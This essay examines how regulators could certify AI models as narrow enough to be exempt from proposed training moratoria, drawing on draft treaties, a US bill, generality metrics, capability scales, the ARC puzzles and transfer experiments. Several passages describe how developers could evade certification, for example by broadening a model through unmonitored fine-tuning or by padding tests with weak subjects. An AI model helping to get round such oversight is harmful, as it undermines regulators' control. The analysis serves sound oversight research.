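# Generality and capability testing to qualify an AI model for a narrow exemption

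## The narrow exemption and what a test would have to prove

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To train the model, the developer runs it on a large amount of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to improve its outputs. Many developers then fine-tune the model for a particular job by training it for a shorter time on a smaller set of data. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The larger models of recent years took more than 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

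A training moratorium forbids developers to train some class of models until a condition holds, for instance until researchers know how to control them. The simplest version is a compute cap, which bans any training run that uses more than a fixed number of FLOP. The people who propose these limits have in mind AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers may soon build such AI, that they are not on track to make it safe first, and that human extinction is a plausible result. The researchers all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

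A model that forecasts rain or predicts the shape of a protein is far from that description, yet a cap based only on the number of arithmetic operations would stop it too once it grew large enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that broad restrictions forgo the benefits of AI development, which is why most such proposals include plans to end the limits eventually. Scher and colleagues list lost beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their plan. Exempting specialised models recovers some of these benefits while the limits are in force.

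The exemption must distinguish narrow models from general ones. A narrow model is one whose useful abilities stay within one declared field, even after modest adaptation. A general model is useful across many unrelated fields, or becomes so after modest adaptation. An authority could tell them apart by evaluation, which means running a model on chosen tasks and scoring the results. A false pass certifies a general model as narrow, and its developer may then legally train the kind of model the moratorium exists to prevent. A false fail denies a certificate to a narrow model, so a useful medical or scientific tool goes unbuilt.

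### Exemptions in the draft treaties

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The cap is low by industry standards. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The agreement also restricts research into better training methods, because a cap on computation alone would leave developers free to improve models by using computation more efficiently.

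Scher and colleagues want those research restrictions to be narrow enough to stop more capable general models while "safe and beneficial narrow AI models" continue, and they promise explicit carve-outs for application-specific uses such as self-driving cars. As their main safeguard for permitted training, inspectors would verify that medium-sized runs use only approved techniques, for example from a whitelist, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as a sign of forbidden research. Checking the training method gives only indirect evidence of what the finished model can do, because a familiar method applied to a broad enough body of text produces a general model.

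A related treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that argues for a halt, comes closer to an exemption procedure. Its *Article IV* lets the treaty's international agency, the ISIA, authorise carve-outs if two thirds of its Executive Council agree. These may cover activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and others, carried out in ways that the agency's Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval.

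The article does not name a test that a model must pass to qualify, but it gives the agency much of what a tester would want. Before a run in the monitored band starts, the state must hand over all training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency can demand checkpoints (saved copies of the model at stages of its training) as well as the final model, and it can halt a run if monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved unless the agency extends the period. The treaty therefore already implies some evaluation, but the drafters left the details of monitoring to an annex they have yet to write, and the meaning of "safe" to the Director-General.

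The oldest of these drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has no exemption. It bans developing, possessing or using any model above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, whatever the model's field. Above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers must show that they follow safety rules. The treaty separately bans artificial general intelligence, which it defines as human-level performance on a wide variety of intellectual tasks without confinement to a specific domain. Falling outside this definition does not exempt a model from the cap, so a protein model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be banned even though it met no part of the definition. Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provides for yearly review. He also lets states add their own criteria, including benchmark scores and the domains in which a system can work.

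Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would permanently bar systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and Finke cites him for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI capability. A superb protein model would be of little concern under this test because it is highly skilled in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled, but only at driving. Aguirre's test is based on the properties that make a model general and able to act, while the treaties mostly rely on the size of the training run. Those properties are much harder to measure than the number of operations used in training.

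### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

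The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the banned class of systems in two ways, and the difference matters for narrow AI. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they used a shorter description, quoted by Common Dreams in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, of an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". The second description no longer covers systems that only match human performance, replaces "a broad range" with "most", and omits the words about modification.

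The later wording is more favourable to specialised models. A scientific model that equals human experts in chemistry, biology and materials science might cover "a broad range" of tasks, but it could hardly cover most domains. However, the later wording also omits the words about modification, which could allow false passes. If the law considers only what a system exhibits, a developer could present a model that shows modest abilities at inspection but would show much greater ones after a week of fine-tuning. The earlier wording addresses this, but a test can't apply the word "easily" until somebody specifies how much money, data and skill the modification may use. Both versions come from the sponsors' public summaries, and a court would go by the wording of the statute.

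Both definitions also have a second branch, which covers any system capable of disempowering humanity or overthrowing the government, regardless of its breadth. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the technology, praised this choice because it targets the dangerous kind of AI without specifying in advance how it would work, TRT Haber reported in *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. The bill also bans certain "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A model confined to chemistry could pass every test of narrowness and still be able to help design chemical weapons.

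Neither the first summary nor the sponsors' release at introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists an exemption for specialised AI. Critics fear that the bill would reach too far. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, which favours business-friendly AI law, told reporters that some executives might say their companies had already crossed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a de facto ban on AI. TRT Haber cited experts who expect superintelligence to be hard to define technically because the boundaries between levels of capability are unclear. If developers cannot tell where the boundary lies, beneficial research near it is also at risk. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reported that he spoke with some excitement of the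 "medical breakthroughs" the technology might bring. His intention is plain enough, but a hospital or drug company still has no way to find out whether its own model qualifies.

A more modest drafting precedent is a draft bill from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Its definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot" excludes a service that gives only contextualised replies and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". An exclusion from a chatbot definition has far lower stakes than permission to exceed a training cap, but the word "unable" is useful. A shop's help service that runs on a general language model may have instructions to discuss only refunds, but that doesn't make it unable to discuss chemistry if a determined user can get round them.

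### Three claims behind a certificate

No moratorium of this kind is in force, and no known body certifies models as narrow to exempt them from one. The requirements for a certificate therefore have to come from the exemption's purpose, which is to let specialised work continue without exempting general models.

The most obvious thing a test would have to prove is confinement, meaning that the model's useful abilities lie within the field its developer declared. A confined weather model, for example, forecasts weather but is of no use in programming or law. A tester can disprove confinement with a single clear success in another field. Proving it is harder, because when the model fails a task, it may lack the ability or the tester may have posed the task badly.

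A certificate must also support the claim that nobody can broaden the model with modest resources after it passes. This evidence is needed before certification because later training may receive no oversight. The book-site treaty counts fine-tuning as training (If Anyone Builds It, *Article II*), and Article IV caps each post-training run, meaning any training after a model's initial large run, at 10^23 FLOP. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval and get no oversight. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a fragment of text). A developer could therefore train a model of 10 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens of new text before reaching 10^22 FLOP. Unless the exemption itself forbade such a run, the owner of a certified model could try to broaden it without the agency knowing. How far this would succeed depends on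 the model, so a certificate would need some evidence about how the model responds to such training.

The remaining claim is that the model lacks agency, meaning that it does not pursue goals through a sequence of actions without step-by-step human direction. Much of the fear behind the moratorium proposals is about systems that act for themselves, and a model with wide knowledge is more dangerous if it can also plan and carry out a long task. But MIRI's agreement and the book-site treaty both include self-driving vehicles among their carve-outs, and a self-driving car acts on its own. The proposals do not resolve this conflict. Under a literal ban on agency, self-driving cars could not get a certificate, even though they are the most familiar example of an exempt system. The claim probably has to be weaker for such models, allowing them to act within the declared field but requiring them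 to show no ability to act outside it.

The number of FLOP used in training is the obvious candidate for a simpler substitute for all this testing, but it doesn't measure what subject matter a model was trained on. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on satellite images counts the same as one on internet text, although the second is far more likely to yield a general model. The count does have the advantage that an inspector can estimate it before training begins and check it against the chips and time the developer used. The unit also varies between drafts. Miotti counts single-precision operations, while the book-site treaty converts to half precision, a coarser format, or takes the raw total if that is higher.

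The relation between FLOP and ability also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and would fall below the monitored band. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The research restrictions in their agreement are meant to stop this progress. If some researchers evade them, the restrictions would at best slow it, and the same number of FLOP would gradually produce a more capable model.

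A declared purpose has the opposite weakness. It concerns the subject matter, but it records what the developer intends, not what the model can do. "Medical technology" is on the treaty's list of possible carve-outs, and a company could fine-tune a general language model on clinical notes and honestly describe it as a medical assistant. The model would keep most of what it had learned about software, persuasion and chemistry. Companies would also have reason to choose descriptions that qualify for the exemption. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work towards meeting the conditions for ending an agreement, whatever those conditions were intended to achieve. An exemption would give firms the same incentive sooner, and a description is easy to write.

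## Measuring breadth across domains

An authority has to test a model in many domains to find out what it can do. Breadth is the number of domains in which the model performs and how evenly it performs across them. To measure breadth, a tester chooses a list of domains, collects tasks of graded difficulty in each, and runs the model on them. The tester then summarises how difficult a task the model can manage and how evenly its successes are distributed across the domains.

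An average score can easily mislead, because models with the same average can differ in breadth. Suppose a tester picks chemistry, law, programming and history, and writes ten tasks for each, from level 1 (the easiest) to level 10. Model A solves levels 1 to 5 in all four domains. Model B solves all ten levels in chemistry and programming but none in law or history. Both solve 20 of the 40 tasks and so average 50%, but A is a mediocre generalist and B is an expert in two fields.

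The variance of the domain scores would distinguish A from B. A scores 5 out of 10 everywhere, so its variance is zero, while B's scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 have a variance of 25. But variance depends on how the tester groups the tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which two agents have the same average over six tasks, and the first looks more general because its scores vary less from task to task. When the researchers sort the same answers into four domains, the first agent fails everything in one of them.

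### The generality metric

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define generality by task difficulty instead of domains. They count an agent as fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low. A fully general agent can therefore be weak, which makes capability and generality separate quantities.

Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the share of tasks at that difficulty that the model solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

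Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

A model that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it has M = Ψ²/2, the smallest value possible for that capability. If a model fails some easy tasks and makes up for them with harder ones, Ψ stays the same but M rises. The spread S measures this excess, and generality Γ is its reciprocal:

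S = √(2M − Ψ²), Γ = 1/S

If each difficulty level is treated as a band one unit wide, the scale runs from 0 to 10. Model A's curve is 1 up to difficulty 5 and 0 after that, which gives Ψ = 5, M = 12.5 and S = 0, so its generality is infinite. Model B solves half the tasks at every level, so its curve is flat at 0.5. Its Ψ is also 5, but M = 25 and S = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

Because infinite values are awkward to compare, there is also a normalised version, γ, which runs from −1 to +1. For a test with a maximum difficulty of q, γ is the square root of 1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ)). If that expression is negative, γ is minus the square root of its absolute value. A γ of 0 means that the model does no better on easy tasks than on hard ones. The table adds two narrower models to the example.

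| Model | What it solves | Tasks solved | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Normalised generality γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Levels 1–5 in four domains | 20 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| B | Levels 1–10 in two domains | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Levels 1–10 in one domain | 10 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 0 |
| D | Levels 1–5 in one domain | 5 | 1.25 | 2.2 | +0.76 |

Models C and D show why an authority could not certify narrowness with γ alone. C is an expert in one field and gets the same γ as B, which covers two. D is the narrowest model in the table because it can do only the easier half of a single field, yet it scores +0.76 because all its successes are on easier tasks. The formula does not consider which domain a success came from. An earlier paper on the metric, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), warned that two systems with the same generality can behave very differently. A tester would need to read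 γ alongside the separate domain scores.

The metric is more useful for finding specialisation within what looks like a single domain. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series, puzzles in which the solver works out a missing letter. Two programs built on arithmetic progressions did very well overall and solved some difficult series. But they missed easy series that followed other patterns, so they scored lower on generality than most of the people. A single score for letter series in a table of domain scores would not have shown this.

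Some of the data also support treating capability and generality separately. Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, capability and normalised generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). But in an object-recognition test of humans, macaques and neural networks, the correlation was 0.92. The researchers suspect this is partly because the test covered only a small range of difficulties.

The results depend on how the tester defines difficulty. One study scored 419 classification programs on a standard set of flower measurements. For the same programs and answers, one definition of difficulty gave a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality, and another gave +0.11.

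### Difficulty on a common scale

A comparison across fields makes sense only if level 5 in law is about as hard as level 5 in chemistry. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents common scales for language models, built with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Of the 18 scales, 11 cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, 5 cover fields of knowledge, and 2, unfamiliarity and length, record features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Each scale has a written rubric from 0 to "5 or above", with sample questions for each level. For example, a puzzle about someone's mistaken belief may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

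The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard test sets). Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To score a model's ability on one scale, the researchers dropped every question that demanded more on another scale and found the demand level at which the model succeeded half the time.

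Meta's large model Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences by this measure. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, while the ability would stay at 4.3. If an exemption relied on average scores, a developer could make a model look incapable outside its field by arguing for harder questions.

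Across the 15 profiles, knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Reasoning, abstraction and social understanding improve in models that work through a problem in many written steps before answering. A small model could therefore know little about most fields and still reason well, and a tester who measured only knowledge would underestimate it.

The profiles also predict success on questions a model has not yet seen, which would help a tester who cannot examine every field. The ADeLe Team, who maintain the method, score these predictions by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. On tasks not used to fit the predictions, the scores range from 0.73 to 0.85 across the 15 models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the work in *Nature* under the same title.

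All 15 models are language models, however, and version 1.0 of the scales covers only text. The knowledge scales are also too coarse to qualify a model for a narrow exemption. Physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy, earth sciences and ecology share one scale. If the questions were spread evenly over the six subjects, a model that had mastered only chemistry would answer about a sixth of them at every level. It would never reach the 50% mark, so its profile would show little ability in the natural sciences.

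Existing benchmarks are a poor source of domain tests. The ADeLe Team checked whether 14 of them measure the abilities their designers claim, and only those. The best, a collection of science problems called SciBench, scored 40% for validity, and nine scored 0%. Most of the benchmarks in the battery require neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other minds. A tester who built a breadth test from existing benchmarks would learn a lot about a model's mathematical ability and little about its social skill.

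### Definitions of general AI as tests of narrowness

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) try to define the opposite of narrow AI precisely enough to score it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. They adapt tests written for people to these domains and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

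The researchers scored GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that this approach finds current systems to be "jagged", meaning that they are strong where a test rewards knowledge but have critical deficits elsewhere, most prominently in storing long-term memories. The paper notes that the psychological theory is old and independent of AI, but that somebody had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests and what result counts as passing. It argues that those choices need to be disclosed.

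A single percentage works reasonably well for tracking progress towards a target, but badly for identifying narrow models, because a low score can mean either that a model is narrow or that it is weak. A protein model and a poor chatbot might both score close to zero, although the chatbot has a little ability in every field. Any score that averages equally weighted domains would also give 50% to both Model A and Model B.

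The European Union needs a test of generality because its AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which the Act describes as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, assembled a pool of experts to develop methods for applying the Act. One result was *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an outside study that does not state the Commission's position.

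Burden and colleagues begin with 14 cognitive abilities and keep the four they consider most pertinent, though they accept that a different selection could be defended. The four are attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, so many scientific models would count as not general-purpose without any test. They score the rest with ADeLe, then either average the results or count how many domains reach a level that regulators would set.

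Burden and colleagues tried this on the same 15 language models. OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33, GPT-4o 3.90, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters, 1.61. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1 scored 4.13, higher than GPT-4o. None of the four domains tests knowledge, which probably helped the smaller model.

The small Llama would fall well short of the levels that Burden and colleagues discuss, which mostly lie between 3 and 4.5. It still would not be narrow, because it can do simple things in many fields. A moratorium that exempted every model that failed to qualify as general-purpose would exempt weak generalists as well as specialists.

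Burden and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean of a model's domain scores with the geometric and harmonic means, which give more weight to low scores. The three hardly differed, because the language models they tested have fairly even abilities, so they suggest that the arithmetic mean may be enough. The models that apply for an exemption would be much less even. A model that scores 5 in three domains and 0.5 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 3.9, the same as GPT-4o's, but a harmonic mean of 1.5, about the same as the small Llama's. Burden and colleagues recommend the harmonic or geometric mean to regulators who want to be cautious about labelling models general-purpose. But with either one, a developer could get an exemption for a broad model by leaving one ability undeveloped, so regulators who want to be cautious about granting exemptions should avoid both.

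The four domains are also mental abilities rather than subjects. An exemption for "medical technology" depends on whether a model is confined to medicine, but a medical chatbot needs comprehension, abstraction and reasoning as much as any other chatbot. It could score highly in all four domains even if it knew nothing about law or software. To test whether a model is confined to one field, an authority would have to add a list of subjects, and ADeLe's five knowledge scales are only a rough start.

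### One factor behind many scores

Testing would take much less work if a model's results in one domain predicted its results in the others. Analysts can check for this pattern with a statistical method called factor analysis. They start with a table of each model's score on each test and look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for most of the differences between models. If the models that do well on one test also do well on all the others, a single factor is enough. Charles Spearman found such a factor in human test results, and psychologists call it g.

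Studies of language models have found something similar, though they disagree on the number of factors. The ADeLe Team compare three of these studies. David Ilić found a single general factor in 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three that year, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and the research organisation Epoch AI found two in 2025. The ADeLe Team attribute the disagreement mainly to changes in the models studied and to test sets that were too limited. For instance, the Epoch analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

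A factor describes the sample it came from. In an imaginary sample, five language models solve 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 levels respectively in each of the four domains used earlier. The domain scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for 100% of the variation. A chemistry model outside the sample solves all ten levels in chemistry. The factor predicts ten levels in law as well, but the model solves none. If the analyst adds this model and three similar specialists, one for each other domain, the correlation between any two domains falls from 1 to about 0.3, and the strongest factor accounts for only 47% of the variation.

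Real data support the same caution. In the maze experiment, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were highly general by the measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They add that a population with a strong common factor may still contain a few very specialised members. The ADeLe Team point out that factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model in the sample has, or that none of them has, because such an ability creates no differences between the models.

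The single factor does not apply to specialised models outside the sample. Language models probably show it because most of them learned from similar collections of general text and differ mainly in how much they learned. A model trained only on protein sequences or satellite measurements lacks that shared background, and its score in its own field does not predict its score in law. If an applicant's model did learn from general text, a high score in one subject is a reason to suspect ability in the others. An authority could reasonably presume that such a model is broad and leave it to the developer to show otherwise, but it could not use the factor to clear a model it had not tested.

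### Choosing and dividing the domains

Every method described here needs a list of abilities or subjects, and no natural list exists. Even the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has versions with different numbers of abilities. Burden and colleagues describe a version with ten broad abilities, while *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes one with sixteen, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Zhou and colleagues also draw on the theory but consider some of its categories, such as working memory and processing speed, not very informative about machines.

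The outcome can depend on how finely the tester divides the subjects. ADeLe's five knowledge scales cover the natural sciences, the applied sciences, the formal sciences, the social sciences and humanities, and everyday knowledge. A research model competent in all the natural sciences and nothing else would cover one domain in five. If the tester split the natural sciences into the six subjects the rubric names and left the other scales alone, the same model would cover six domains in ten. A superhuman version of this model would be legal on the first list but illegal on the second under a law that bans AI that exceeds people "across most domains", the wording Sanders and Casar now use.

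Coarse categories can also hide breadth. The applied-sciences scale includes medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and engineering. A model that could do the work of a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer might still count as competent in only one domain and be wrongly certified as narrow.

The ADeLe Team have found that the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant", provided that researchers check how well the categories predict a model's results and keep those that work. Several different sets of categories can forecast the same successes and failures but still give different domain counts, which is a concern for a certificate that depends on counting domains.

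A small group of people draws up the lists. All four researchers who wrote the European framework also worked on ADeLe, on which the framework relies. One of them, Hernández-Orallo, led the work on the generality metric and has been appointed to the scientific panel of the EU AI Office. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have this expertise, but one group's view of what counts as a domain can then shape the theory, the test and the advice that regulators receive. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published alternative scales of AI capability in 2025, with experts assigning the levels, and Google DeepMind proposed a different set of categories in March 2026.

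A developer who wanted a certificate could ask for the test to include many subjects in which its model does very badly, since each one lowers the average score. An authority can remove this advantage by fixing the list of subjects before it sees any applications and by judging a model on its best result outside the declared field, which extra subjects cannot lower. Dividing subjects finely would then hurt honest applicants, because a good chemistry model will probably have some success in pharmacology and materials science. The authority would therefore have to decide in advance which neighbouring subjects belong to the declared field.

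## Measuring how well a model learns tasks outside its field

Domain scores measure only what a model can do when it is tested. Suppose two protein models do no better than chance at sorting legal contracts by type. A tester then gives each model 500 correctly sorted contracts to learn from. One still does no better than chance, while the other sorts 85% of new contracts correctly. A breadth test could not have distinguished the two models, even though the second model's owner could broaden it in an afternoon.

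Transfer is how much a model's earlier training helps it learn a task outside its field. A certificate has to support the claim that nobody can broaden the model with modest resources, so testers need to measure how well it learns new tasks as well as how it performs.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much it practised) and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. If two systems have the same priors and experience,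 the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the test demands something that practice did not teach. Let T be the shortest program that performs best in practice, and S the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. Then:

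Generalisation difficulty = H(S|T) / H(S)

If the shortest description of S is 1,000 bits and the shortest program that produces S from T is 200 bits, the difficulty is 0.2. If T already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. No general procedure can compute these shortest lengths, so an authority could not calculate the difficulty for an applicant, but the formula can guide test design.

Chollet also separates the learner from what it produces. A network that plays one game is a "skill program", and the procedure that builds and trains such networks is the intelligent system. Any untrained network learns something if an engineer trains it on enough data, so a tester must work out how much of a candidate's progress comes from its earlier training.

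### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. Solving one takes only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. It doesn't require language or factual knowledge.

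ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format and harder rules. An ARC-AGI-1 rule might be that objects fall to the bottom. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), though *ARC-AGI-2* reported a measured average of 2.7 minutes for the latter. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, at least two people found the solution, but overall people solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted.

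AI scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen very quickly. In May 2025 the best systems scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In early 2026 the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems scored 2.5 to 3 times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and interpreted this gap as showing fundamental limitations in combining rules. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

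A screen for narrowness should give general models high scores and narrow models low scores, and the puzzles do not reliably do this. They are also nearly useless for ranking the best models, because those models score near the maximum, but the screen does not have to rank them.

| System | Kind | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | General model | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | General model for text and images | 22.7% | 1.9% |
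| Cognizant's transformer, 75 million parameters | Trained only on ARC puzzles | about 76% | about 17% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | Trained only on ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | Untrained until it meets each puzzle | 20–34% | 4% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, and the public ones tend to be easier, so small gaps mean little. The large gaps are still a problem for a screen, because an authority that refused every model scoring above 40% on ARC-AGI-1 would let Nemotron through and stop the Tiny Recursive Model, which can only do puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the company's model took about four hours to train and test on a single chip and could not replace large language models across every task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the corresponding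 objection to Chollet's whole approach, that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

High scores are also hard to interpret because models may have trained on similar tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that, in a test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid without being told that the numbers stood for colours. They conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they can't say how much this helped. Brute force is an older weakness. In the first competition, in 2020, entries that mostly searched through huge numbers of possible programs together solved 49% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

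An authority could still treat a high score as a reason to investigate. A weather model that solves 90% of these puzzles has almost certainly learned something besides weather. A low score would be weak evidence of narrowness, particularly if the model needs an adapter, an added component that converts the puzzle grid into input the model can take.

### Comparing the candidate with an untrained copy

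CompressARC shows why testers need a control. It has no training before it sees a puzzle, yet it solves at least a fifth of the first set. If a candidate adapted to the puzzles and also solved a fifth, its earlier training might have contributed nothing.

The basic transfer experiment measures how much a candidate model's earlier training helps it learn a task outside its declared field. The tester chooses a task, such as writing computer code, and sets aside some of the data for a final test. One copy of the candidate keeps its trained parameters and learns from the remaining data. A second network with the same design learns from the same data but starts with random parameters. The tester then runs both on the final test. Any advantage of the first over the second comes from the candidate's earlier training.

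Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, ran this experiment at OpenAI with transformers of many sizes. They trained some from scratch on Python, a programming language. They trained others on 24 billion characters of English text and then fine-tuned them on Python. A third group trained on a mixture of text and other programming languages before Python. They compared the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of unseen Python.

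A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they expressed it as an amount of data. They worked out how much Python a network trained from scratch would have needed to match the fine-tuned one. The extra amount, beyond what the fine-tuned model actually saw, is the effective data transferred. When Python is scarce, it follows a simple formula:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters. D_F is the number of characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The researchers fitted the constants k, α and β to their results. A larger k means more transfer overall, a smaller α means the two subjects are closer, and β measures how quickly transfer grows with model size. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

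For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python (roughly the length of a short novel), (D_F)^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Training on English first was therefore equivalent to about 475 times the Python data the model was trained on. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Earlier training | Parameters | Python seen | Effective data transferred | Multiple of Python seen |
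|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| Text | 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| Text | 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,140 |
| Text and other code | 40 million | 300,000 | 546 million | 1,820 |

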